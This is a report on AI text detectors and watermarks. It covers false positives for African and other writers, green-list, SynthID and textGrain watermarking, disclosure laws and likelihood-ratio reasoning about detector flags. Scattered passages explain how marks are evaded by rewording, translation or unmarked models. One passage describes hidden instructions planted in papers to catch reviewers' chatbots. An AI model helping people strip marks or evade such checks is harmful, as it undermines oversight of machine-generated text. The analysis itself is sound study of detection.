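*2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026), a statement by the Foundation's director-general on June 22, explains that the Foundation used no AI tools in its review because of concerns about consent and ownership of unpublished work. Those concerns applied less to the five winning stories, which were already online. The Foundation interviewed the regional winners about how they worked, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. It concluded that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories. Nazir then won the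 overall prize, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*.

Drafts are better evidence than a detector score because they can show how a story developed, but a writer could fabricate them. The Foundation's statement includes none of the documents, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. Nazir has been cleared, but researchers can't treat the story as a confirmed false positive when calculating a detector's error rate.

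### The Caine Prize and earlier winners

In October 2026, The Atlantic raised the same suspicion about "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, which had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had labelled the whole story AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and suggested that the technology is biased against African writers, but acknowledged that he did not know it well.

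The prize's organisers reviewed the case for a month and upheld the award. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence of generative AI, according to the Caine Prize's *Press* page. From 2027, the prize will require AI declarations and publish its procedure for handling such concerns. The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, by contrast, dropped a French-language novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after an inquiry, although Orélien denied using AI.

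The Atlantic defended its article by telling NPR that Pangram had rated the stories of all 25 previous Caine winners as 100% human. Scroll.in reported that Jenna Russell, a research scientist at Pangram, said no Commonwealth Prize stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. With five regional winners a year since 2012, that would be about 65 stories, although some came from Canada, Europe, Australia or New Zealand.

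These checks suggest that Pangram doesn't routinely mistake African or Caribbean literary English for machine text. If it did, it should have flagged some of the older stories too. But the samples are small enough that the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 11% given no flags among 25 stories, or nearly 5% given none among 65. Pangram may also have seen some of these published stories in training, and people who read a lot of chatbot prose may have begun to write more like it. So the older stories don't settle whether Pangram was right about Nazir or Kundizeza.

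Bias can also affect which texts people run through a detector. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, attributes the accusations to racism, and others ask who decides which texts to check. Suppose there are 1,000 African stories and 1,000 British ones, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of each group. If critics check all the African stories but only 100 of the British ones, they will falsely accuse about ten African writers and one British writer. In the Commonwealth case, readers apparently checked all five regional winners, and the South African and New Zealand stories did not attract the same accusations. But critics had no comparable reason to check the thousands of stories that did not win.

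### The detection equity gap

The other harm is a lack of working tools, which worries WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video and technology. In March 2023 it set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. In the WITNESS report *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak (2025) use the term "detection equity gap" for the difference between what detectors can do technically and how useful they are where people need them most. They attribute the gap to scarce resources, too little local involvement in developing the tools, and training data that lacks local languages, accents and public figures.

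WITNESS's most quoted figure is that 36% of the cases its experts analysed produced no reliable result. The figure appears in *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, which describes more than 40 real cases. If the percentage refers to those cases, it represents about 15 of them. Fact-checkers probably sent in the cases they found hardest, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary material. It is also not a false positive rate, because an inconclusive result does not label genuine material as AI-generated.

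This evidence comes mainly from audio, images and video. In a recording said to feature Georgia's president, loud music hid the traces the tools look for. A video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor in quality for the tools to analyse. Experts could not reach a conclusion about a suspected walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's civil war, because radio sound differs from the recordings used to train the tools.

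The 36% figure can't be applied to text detectors, because written text has no background noise or video compression. But unrepresentative training data also affects text detectors, as the studies of Hausa and Indian languages suggest. A forwarded message that mixes English with Swahili may differ from a text detector's training data as much as a radio recording differs from an audio detector's.

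The experts also dealt with false claims that real material was fake. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a genuine video of his speech as a deepfake. The experts confirmed that the video was authentic, but found this harder to show than manipulation would have been. Writers accused of using AI face the same difficulty in showing that their work is their own.

WITNESS designed TRIED, short for "Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection", to make developers consider these conditions. It is a checklist with no test files or scores, although WITNESS calls it a benchmark. Its six areas are real-world performance, clear explanations, accessibility, fairness, durability, and fit with other methods of verification. Its criteria include whether developers tested a tool on material from the internet before release, and whether users can afford it and use it in their own language. A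 fact-checker could use the checklist to question a vendor, but would need a separate test to learn how often the tool is wrong.

### Price, access and local calibration

Price affects both harms. Pangram 4.1 costs $0.05 per 100 words through its standard API, so checking 10,000 messages of 500 words would cost $2,500. An American university may be able to afford that, but a small newsroom in Malawi may not. Free open-source detectors are the obvious alternative, but Jabarian and Imas found that some wrongly flag most human texts. Institutions with the least money may therefore use the detectors most likely to produce false accusations.

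Desai and colleagues found that prompting a general-purpose model is much cheaper. But model companies charge by the token, so checking a text costs more in languages that the tokenizer splits into many tokens.

Local data can improve a detector. In a test cited by anlen and Wojciak, open-source deepfake detectors did poorly on real cases but improved significantly after further training on representative examples. For text, a simpler first step is to reset the detector's threshold using local human writing, as the Kazakh study did. A Kenyan examination board could do this with essays written before 2022, if the detector reports a numerical score and the board has permission to use the essays.

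### Measuring false positives by country

No published study appears to compare a leading detector's false positive rates on Nigerian, Kenyan or Indian English with its rates on British or American English. Anyone who calls the detectors fair to these writers, or biased against them, is extrapolating from other groups.

A study could measure these rates with the following design:

1. Collect at least 3,000 human texts from each country, all written before ChatGPT's release, with the same mix of essays, news and fiction. Each text should come from a different writer and be about 500 words long.
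2. Record each writer's first language and schooling, and remove differences in formatting that could reveal a text's source.
3. Run several current detectors and prompted models on all the texts, using the same thresholds for every country.
4. Generate machine texts on the same topics, including some in each local variety of English, to measure how many each detector misses.

A sample of 3,000 is large enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2%. If a detector flagged none of the 3,000, its actual rate would probably be below 0.1%. Running Pangram on the human texts for six countries would cost about $4,500, so finding suitable texts would probably be harder than paying for the test.

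The same collection could test the claim about "delve". Researchers could count how often writers in each country used words that chatbots favour, then replace those words with plainer ones and run the detectors again. If the detectors then flagged fewer Nigerian essays, vocabulary would be part of the cause. Human readers could also judge the essays, some seeing the writer's name and country and others only the text. A difference between the two groups' judgements would reveal prejudice about the writer, which changing the detectors could not correct.

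## Watermarks and other marks added at generation

Detectors may treat Nigerian and American English differently because they classify a text by how it is written. A watermark test instead checks for a statistical pattern that the developer's software added during generation, using a secret key. People writing their own texts do not have the key, so their choice of plain or formal words should barely affect the result. The test can find only text from a model whose developer added such a pattern. Google has done this for Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI started in 2026, when a new EU law took effect.

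### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a method that later watermarks build on. It has four steps:

1. Before the model picks a token, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to start a random number generator.
2. The generator assigns a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, to a "green" list and the rest to a "red" one. The lists change at every position.
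3. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, then picks a token as usual.
4. To test a finished text, the detector rebuilds the lists at every position and counts the green tokens. It needs the key but not the language model.

Suppose γ is one half and δ is 2. If green and red tokens would otherwise be equally likely, the bonus raises the chance of a green one from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives a single red token a probability of 99%, that token still has at least a 93% chance of being chosen, so the watermark rarely forces a bad choice.

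The detector then calculates how far the number of green tokens, s, lies above the number expected by chance. For a text of T tokens, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula as

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

A human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If a watermarked model wrote the text, with a free choice at half of the positions and almost none at the others, about 88 of the free choices and 50 of the forced ones would be green, or 138 in total. The z-score would be 38 / 7.1, or 5.4, and fewer than one human text in ten million would score that high.

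A threshold of 117 green tokens would wrongly flag about one in 100 human texts of this length. Raising it to 129 would reduce that to fewer than one in 30,000.

### Why style should matter little

The calculation requires no sample of human writing. As *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) explains, green and red tokens should be equally common in unmarked text when the two lists are the same size. This applies equally to TOEFL essays and newspaper columns, in Hausa or English.

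Watermark tests don't necessarily produce fewer false positives than conventional detectors. A watermark test set to a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 97 of the 9,687 English human texts on which Pangram made no errors. But its errors would be spread largely at random among writers. Someone whose first essay is wrongly flagged has only a 1% chance of having the next one flagged, whereas a conventional detector may keep flagging a writer whose style triggers it.

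Style can still affect the score somewhat. If a writer repeats a stock phrase ten times, the same tokens follow the same words each time, so their colors repeat too, but the formula treats them as independent results. The detector can avoid this by counting each repeated phrase once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the bell-curve approximation behind the z-score also produces more false positives in practice than expected.

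Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification* that using one permanent green list makes a watermark more robust to editing but easier to reverse-engineer. A permanent list would also put writers who happen to favour green words at greater risk of being wrongly flagged in everything they wrote.

### SynthID-Text

The green-list method slightly changes which words a model tends to use. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes it as changing only how the software picks tokens, without affecting the model's training.

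Its method is called tournament sampling. In a small example with two rounds, the text so far is "The soup was hot and".

1. The software draws four candidates according to the model's probabilities: "salty", "thick", "thick" and "spicy". A likely word can appear more than once.
2. The key and the preceding tokens give every word a value of 0 or 1 for each round. In the first round, "salty" and "spicy" have 1 and "thick" has 0.
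3. "Salty" beats the first "thick", and "spicy" beats the second. The software would settle a tie at random.
4. In the second round, "salty" has 0 and "spicy" has 1, so the model writes "spicy".

The detector recomputes these values for every token in a text and averages them. Human text should average about 0.5. In a match between two different tokens, the winner has a value of 1 three-quarters of the time, so marked text averages more than 0.5. A match between two identical tokens does not raise the average.

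When SynthID-Text uses two candidates in each match, every word keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. Nemecek and colleagues point out that this guarantee applies only to single responses. With one fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that changes the probabilities.

Google itself tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which explains the company's own version of the method, reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked answers. These ratings measure the quality of the answers, not the accuracy of the detector. Nemecek and colleagues found that no provider had published how it calibrated its detector.

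In tests of the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two downloadable models, the watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. In code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other, but detection was close to chance.

### Short, predictable and rewritten text

Code is hard to mark because a program often needs one exact token at a given point. Editing can also weaken a green-list watermark. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, a surviving token still counts as evidence only if the earlier tokens that determined its green list also survive.

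| Text of 200 tokens | Expected green tokens | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 100 | 0 |
| Marked, free choice at 100 positions | 138 | 5.4 |
| Same text, a quarter replaced, lists based on one earlier token | 121 | 3.0 |
| Same text, a quarter replaced, lists based on four earlier tokens | 109 | 1.3 |
| Marked, free choice at 20 positions, as in some code | 108 | 1.1 |

About one human text in seven would score as high as the marked code in the last row. Marked text is easier to detect when it is longer, because its z-score grows with the square root of its length. At 400 tokens, the marked text in the second row would score 7.6.

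OpenAI has published detection rates for its own watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. Detection also fell to 17% when a quarter of the words changed.

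Some of that weakness comes from the design. At each position, textGrain divides the vocabulary into blocks and picks a numbered column at random. The key and the column determine how probability shifts between the blocks, and a budget limits how much of the model's randomness the key can remove. This limit keeps answers to the same prompt varied, whereas in Gumbel-max, an older method, the key determines the next token completely.

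Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that textGrain watermarks are harder to detect than Gumbel-max watermarks in heavily edited text. They let the text length, n, grow while the share of surviving marked tokens falls as n^(−p) and the model's uncertainty falls as n^(−q). In their basic setting, a test can detect textGrain only if p + q is below 1/2, but Gumbel-max is detectable whenever 2p + q is below 1.

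In a text of 10,000 tokens where the model's first choice usually has a probability of 90%, q is 0.25. The boundary then lies where about 10% of textGrain's marked tokens survive, compared with about 3% for Gumbel-max. The theorem concerns very long texts, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the difference. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to textGrain's limited number of columns, not to its budget. They constructed a scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain but remains detectable where textGrain is not, so answers can vary without this loss.

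The weakness on edited text benefits honest writers, because a watermark test should rarely flag an essay for light correction. If a model changes 15 words in a student's 750-word essay, about 20 of the essay's 1,000 tokens come from the model. Even if all 20 were green, the z-score would rise by only 0.6. By contrast, Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited abstracts in one test. When Claude models began to carry a watermark, Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that cleaning up a human draft could stamp it as AI. That concern is realistic if the model rewords the draft heavily, but much less so if it only corrects a few commas.

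People can also avoid the mark by choosing another model. The software that picks tokens adds the watermark, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave that step out. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-generated, half of them by marked models, and that the test catches 80% of marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 40 essays and wrongly flag 9, leaving 60 machine-generated essays among the other 951. A negative result would reduce the chance that an essay is machine-generated only from 10% to about 6%.

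### Watermarks across languages

Translation replaces almost every token, so a green list rebuilt from the translated words has no connection to the original choices. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He et al., 2024) found that existing watermarks weaken when text is translated. It proposes X-SIR, which groups words that have the same meaning in different languages, so that a green word is more likely to stay green when translated.

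If the translating model adds a watermark, the translation carries a new mark. Anthropic confirms that this happens with Claude, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. A school that treated the mark as proof of cheating would therefore accuse a Kazakh student who wrote an essay unaided and had Claude translate it into English. It could also miss a student who generated an essay with Claude and translated it with unmarked software, since the translated text could have no detectable mark.

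Even without translation, a watermark may be weaker in some languages. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) had a small Llama model reword Wikipedia paragraphs in English, Spanish, French and Russian while adding a watermark, and compared outputs of 400 to 600 tokens. With a strong watermark, the reworded text lost more of the original meaning in the other three languages than in English. The model was trained mostly on English, so it may have had fewer good alternative wordings in the other languages, but the tool that measured meaning may also have been more accurate in English.

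Tokenizers could make the gap much larger. At the rate of the Hindi sentence about the cat, 150 words of Hindi split into bytes would take about 2,000 tokens. If the model had a free choice at only 100 of them, the text would have about 1,038 green tokens and a z-score of 1.7. An English text of 200 tokens with as many free choices would have a z-score of 5.4. This is an extreme case, and some detectors give less weight to positions where the model had little choice. The mark would be easier to miss in such a language, but human writers would be no more likely to be falsely flagged.

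*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) proposes LUNA, a method that accounts for differences in word structure, word order and script when deciding where to place the signal. It is unknown whether deployed watermarks work equally well in different languages. Nemecek and colleagues found no provider that had published separate results by language or user group.

### Searchable logs and signed metadata

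A provider could instead store everything its models generate and check suspicious texts against that record. The text would need no mark, so short answers and code would be easier to trace if they were distinctive enough. Searching by meaning could also find reworded passages, though it might match human writing that makes the same points.

Dathathri and colleagues object that checking text against a record of model outputs would require providers to coordinate and would threaten privacy, because they would have to store all interactions with their models. The record would also miss text generated by a model running on a private computer. A match would not by itself show that a model wrote the text, since a person may have pasted in their own essay and asked for corrections.

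Signed metadata is a note attached to a file. Under an open standard called C2PA, the provider signs the note with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one. The provider can therefore publish a checking tool without making forgery easier. Most text watermarks are added and detected with the same secret key, so someone who obtained the key could add the watermark to text written by a person.

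Signed metadata is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. OpenAI writes that metadata can also disappear when people upload an image, take a screenshot or change the file format. Metadata offers almost no help in identifying machine-generated essays and messages, which people usually paste from a chat window.

### Which providers mark text

In late 2026, practice differed among the three largest American developers.

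| Provider | Text with a watermark | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output from 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible EU users, in a rollout announced on October 5; API text if the customer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Text from Gemini's consumer products | No public tool as of September |

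Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several models from before August 2026 as models that mark their output. The mark may be unreliable in six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control word choice. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use the detector, as can some companies that must check their own output. Anthropic has a free public checker for signed files, but not for text.

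Meta and Microsoft have signed the same voluntary EU code as the other three companies. The code commits them to marking content and providing detection, but signing it doesn't show that either company already marks text.

A university could apply to Anthropic for access to its detector, but a student it accused usually couldn't repeat the test. OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because the tool might miss watermarks or produce false positives. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark and later left OpenAI, said he was "disappointed" at the lack of effective public tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

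Outsiders also can't confirm what information the marks carry. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user. Nemecek and colleagues accept that this is true of the published method, but note that a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches. Only an audit of the keys could rule this out.

Many separate keys would make detection less reliable even for an honest tester. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, each with its own key, so a reader would have to check a post with all of them. If every test had a false positive rate of 1% and the errors were independent, a human text would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. To keep the overall rate near 1%, each company would need a rate of about 0.01%. In the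 green-list example, that would raise the threshold from 117 green tokens to 127, and more short or edited machine texts would go undetected.

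## Disclosure laws and detector scores as evidence

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark the text their systems generate. It also requires some publishers to tell readers when a model wrote the text. China has had labelling rules for generated text since September 2025. California and India also regulate AI-generated content, but their rules don't cover text. These laws don't determine whether a particular student or novelist used AI, so universities, courts and publishers still have to decide what a detector score proves in each case.

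### Text under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark generated text so that software can recognise it, and to provide a means of detecting it. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, must visibly disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The European Commission (2026) gives many examples in its guidelines on Article 50. The table shows how the two duties apply to some common kinds of text.

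| Text | Must the provider mark it? | Must the user disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A generated essay that a student hands in | Yes | No, because nobody publishes it |
| A newspaper's AI summary of an article on a council decision | Yes | Yes, unless an editor has reviewed it |
| An AI translation of a news article | No | Yes, unless a person has reviewed it |
| A generated, self-published book on climate change | Yes | Yes, unless a competent person has reviewed it |
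| A generated fantasy novel | Yes | No |

The visible label is therefore irrelevant to most of the disputes that detectors cause. Schools can ban AI and literary prizes can require writers to declare its use, but they do so under their own rules rather than disclosure laws.

Providers do not have to mark source code, very short outputs such as captions, messages that only machines read, or text that has had only spelling and grammar correction or minor stylistic polishing. They do have to mark rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning, and the Commission says that borderline cases need individual assessment. Providers may also mark more than the rules require. For example, Anthropic's watermark appears in Claude's translations, although the guidelines exempt translation. A mark therefore shows that a model chose the words, but not that the writer broke any rule.

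The exemption for reviewed publications has two conditions. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, including its facts, and a person or organisation must take editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check or a quick approval does not count. The exemption lapses if a model substantially changes the text after the editor approves it. An article without a label could therefore be human writing, AI writing that qualifies for the exemption, or AI writing published in breach of the law.

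### The code of practice and the deadlines

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, that companies can follow to show that they comply. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) describes the code's rules for text. Providers must add an imperceptible watermark to free-form text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words of English. Most other content also needs signed metadata, which free-form text cannot carry. Detection must normally be free, and providers must delete a submitted text as soon as they have checked it.

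The Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to give providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output, a grace period that has now ended. The amendment did not delay the duty to disclose published text. Text that a model generated before August 2 needs a label if the publisher releases it after that date. Companies that signed the code have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another.

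The guidelines took longer than the law. The European Commission approved their content on July 20, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By November 5, its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions.

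National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce Article 50. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

An authority can find a provider in breach without identifying anybody's text. It could ask the provider's chatbot for several hundred essays, run them through the provider's own detector and count how many it flags. To check a publisher, it could ask who reviewed an article and when. A publisher that denies using AI at all is harder to check, because the authority would need a watermark, a witness or a detector score.

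### China, California and India

| Law | Does it cover text? | Who must act | Main exemptions | How a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025 | Yes | AI services add labels, platforms check for them and users declare AI content | A service may omit the visible label at a user's request if it keeps a log | Platforms' checks and the services' logs |
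| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which took effect in August 2026 | No | AI services with more than a million monthly users mark images, video and audio | Text and smaller services | Investigations by the state attorney general and local government lawyers |
| India's amended IT rules, in force since February 2026 | No | AI services and platforms label realistic audio, images and video | Text and routine editing | Users' declarations and platforms' technical checks |

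China's measures go further than the EU's by requiring platforms to look for AI content. Chatbots and writing tools must put a visible notice in or around generated text, and a hidden label in the metadata of any file they produce. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. A platform that finds this label must tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If the platform finds no hidden label and the user has declared nothing, but it detects other traces of generation, it must label the content as suspected AI.

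That last rule matters most for text, because a paragraph pasted into a post has no file metadata. The platform has to rely on the user's honesty or on a detector, and when a detector gives a false positive, human writing gets a public label. A user who asks for text without the visible notice must accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months, so investigators can trace some unlabelled text to an account. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, providers should not process information about a text's creator to mark it.

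California's law defines generative AI broadly enough to include systems that write text, but its marking and detection duties mention only images, video and audio. India's government proposed a definition in October 2025 that could have covered text. The final rules apply only to audio and visual material that people could mistake for a real person or event.

### Whether marking should be compulsory

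Supporters of compulsory marking can argue that detection is unreliable, since most readers cannot recognise machine-generated text and some detectors flag human writing as machine-generated. They can add that the law should require providers to record when a model wrote a text, because only the provider knows this for certain when the text is generated. Marking can solve the problem only if providers comply, the marks survive ordinary use, and the people affected can check them in their own language.

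Large companies seem likely to comply. The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the EU code by November 18, 2026, and that 103 of them, including the largest American developers, had signed the section on marking. The legal duty also applies to companies that have not signed, but it is hard to enforce against people who run a downloaded model without a watermark. In comments on the code's second draft, WITNESS (2026) listed the requirements for such open-weight models among four areas that needed strengthening.

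Editing or translation can erase a text watermark, which is a bigger weakness. The Act requires marking to be effective and robust only as far as technically feasible, and it sets no minimum detection rate. A provider may therefore be able to comply with a mark that a student can remove by rewording an essay.

Access to detectors is also limited. The guidelines say that people who may encounter AI content must have a means of detecting it, but the code lets providers restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. One reason is that text watermarks are less reliable, so a public tool would mislead more people. Another is that a public tool would let a cheat keep editing an essay until the watermark disappeared. The restriction hurts accused students, who usually can't repeat the test.

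The code's threshold of 200 tokens amounts to fewer words in some languages than in English, and providers have not published detection rates by language. An authority could measure these rates itself by testing chatbots. With 300 Greek essays and a detection rate of 80%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious difference from English.

If marking is compulsory, readers may also assume that unmarked text was written by a person, when it could have come from a model that does not mark its output. Detection tools can reduce this risk by reporting "no mark found" instead of "human".

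Supporters can reply that a legal duty to disclose can be useful without a perfect test. A newspaper that wants to obey the law will label its generated summaries or have an editor check them, even if nobody could catch it breaking the law. Its records and staff can also provide evidence. A publisher that conceals its use of AI risks a fine even if everything it published was true. This reply is convincing for organisations with a name, employees and something to lose. But the duty does little about anonymous accounts, and it puts honest publishers at a disadvantage if readers trust labelled text less.

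There is a case for compulsory marking even if marks do not replace detectors. Marking costs little, it catches people who copy a chatbot's answer unchanged, and a well-designed test rarely flags text that someone wrote unaided. The case for relying on marks alone is much weaker, because the text that matters most in a dispute is often edited, translated or too short to carry a reliable mark.

### The likelihood ratio of a flag

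A detector's flag counts against a writer only to the extent that it is more probable if a model wrote the text than if the writer did. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = true positive rate / false positive rate

If a detector flags 90% of machine-generated essays and 1% of human ones, a machine-generated essay is 90 times as likely to be flagged as a human one. Whoever judges the case starts with the odds they would have given before seeing the flag that the essay was machine-generated, and multiplies them by this likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

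The ratio can be used to compare very different kinds of evidence. Suspicions from the university lecturers who judged German thesis excerpts had a ratio of only 1.6, while those from the five expert readers of English articles averaged about 16. Pangram's results on English in the November 2026 comparison imply a ratio of about 3,000, even if its actual false positive rate was near the top of the plausible range.

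The same detector can have a very different ratio for another group of writers. In the table, the detector catches 90% of machine-generated essays, and only its false positive rate for the writer's group changes. The 12% starting point comes from a survey of British undergraduates cited by the education technology founder Do (2026) in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*. In 2026, 12% of respondents said they had put AI-generated text directly into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. The share of essays containing such text is probably lower, since a student who did this once may have written everything else unaided. The 50% starting point represents a student already in serious doubt because of other evidence.

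| False positive rate for the writer's group | Likelihood ratio | Probability of machine text, starting from 12% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 92% | 99% |
| 5% | 18 | 71% | 95% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 38% | 82% |

A disciplinary panel that decides on the balance of probabilities needs only to find guilt more likely than not. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector's flag alone would meet that standard, but about 29 of every 100 students punished on that basis would have written their own essays.

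The calculation uses only the fact that the detector flagged the essay, not the score it gave. A score just above the threshold is usually weaker evidence than one close to the maximum, so no one should apply the average ratio for all flagged essays to a student with a borderline score.

### When nobody knows the writer's false positive rate

A panel often has no measured false-positive rate for writers like the one it is judging. Suppose a Kazakh student writes an essay in English, and the panel thinks it equally likely that the detector wrongly flags 0.1% or 10% of such essays. The two possible ratios are 900 and 9. Averaging them to get a ratio of about 450 would be a mistake.

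The panel needs the overall chance that the detector would flag a human essay, which is the average of the two false positive rates, or 5.05%. Dividing 90% by 5.05% gives a ratio of about 18, far closer to the pessimistic figure than to the optimistic one. Even if the panel is 90% confident in the lower rate, the ratio falls from 900 to about 83. A small chance that a detector has a high false positive rate for a group can therefore make a flag much weaker evidence.

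Testing the detector on similar writing reduces the uncertainty, but small samples don't reduce it much. If a university runs the detector on 30 old essays by Kazakh students and it flags none, the actual false positive rate could still be about 10%. If the detector catches 90% of machine-generated text, the university would then know only that the ratio is probably above 9. Do mentions a study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. The false positive rate there could still be about 2%, which would make the ratio 45 at the same detection rate.

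Several flags may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. If a second detector flags 95% of the machine-generated essays that the first caught, but also half of the human essays that the first wrongly flagged, its flag adds a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. Multiplying the two detectors' separate likelihood ratios would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The same problem arises when one detector flags five essays by the same student, because the student's style may have triggered it every time.

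A flag is also weaker evidence of misconduct than of machine wording. Suppose a university lets students correct their language with AI, and 20% of its innocent students do so. If a detector flagged 64% of their essays, as Pangram did with lightly edited abstracts, and 1% of unaided essays, it would flag 13.6% of innocent students. If it also flagged 90% of students who broke the rules, they would be about 6.6 times as likely to be flagged as innocent students overall, and 90 times as likely as those who wrote unaided.

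### Decisions by universities and courts

Some universities have concluded that the risk of false accusations is too high. Vanderbilt University in the United States was an early example, switching off Turnitin's detector in 2023. According to Do, it multiplied Turnitin's reported false positive rate of 1% by the roughly 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before, which implied about 750 wrongly flagged papers. That figure is slightly too high because it assumes that people wrote all the papers. The University of Cape Town stopped using AI detectors in October 2025, and Curtin University in Australia turned off Turnitin's from January 2026.

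Courts usually examine how a university or school reached its decision, not who wrote the essay. In a case reported in early 2026, a New York state court ruled that Adelphi University had no valid basis for its finding against a first-year student whose essay Turnitin had flagged. The court overturned the finding and ordered the university to clear the student's record.

An American school did better in court in late 2024 because it had evidence beyond a detector's flag. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to change the grade of a student it had disciplined for using AI on a history project. Turnitin had flagged the work, but the school also had three facts that would each have raised suspicion without a detector: the document's revision history showed large pasted passages, it showed 52 minutes of work compared with seven to nine hours for other students,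 and the project cited books that did not exist.

A detector's result would face a stricter test as expert evidence in an American federal court. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes this test, the Daubert standard, which is named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. A judge considers whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Mikros doubts that current detection methods can easily meet this standard, partly because of their high false positive rates for second-language writers.

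That objection is weaker for the best detectors of 2026 on ordinary English prose, where published tests show low error rates. It remains strong for groups that nobody has tested, such as writers of Nigerian legal English. University hearings don't have to apply the Daubert standard, but a detector's error rate is just as relevant there.

### Decisions by publishers

Editors increasingly use detectors to screen submissions, and some writers say the tools have wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated, according to an October NPR report, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026). The organisers of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize and the Caine Prize instead relied on drafts and other records of the writing process to clear their winners.

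In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected 497 papers because reviewers linked to them had used language models after agreeing not to. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers sent out for review, telling any language model to include particular phrases, chosen at random, in its answer. This let them calculate the false positive rate. Someone who wrote a review unaided would almost never use those phrases by chance, so the likelihood ratio was very high whatever the reviewer's first language. The method catches only people who give the file to a chatbot and keep its wording. A teacher could hide instructions in an essay question in the same way, but a student who retyped the question for a chatbot would avoid them, and one who used a screen reader might hear them.

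### Detectors as one signal among several

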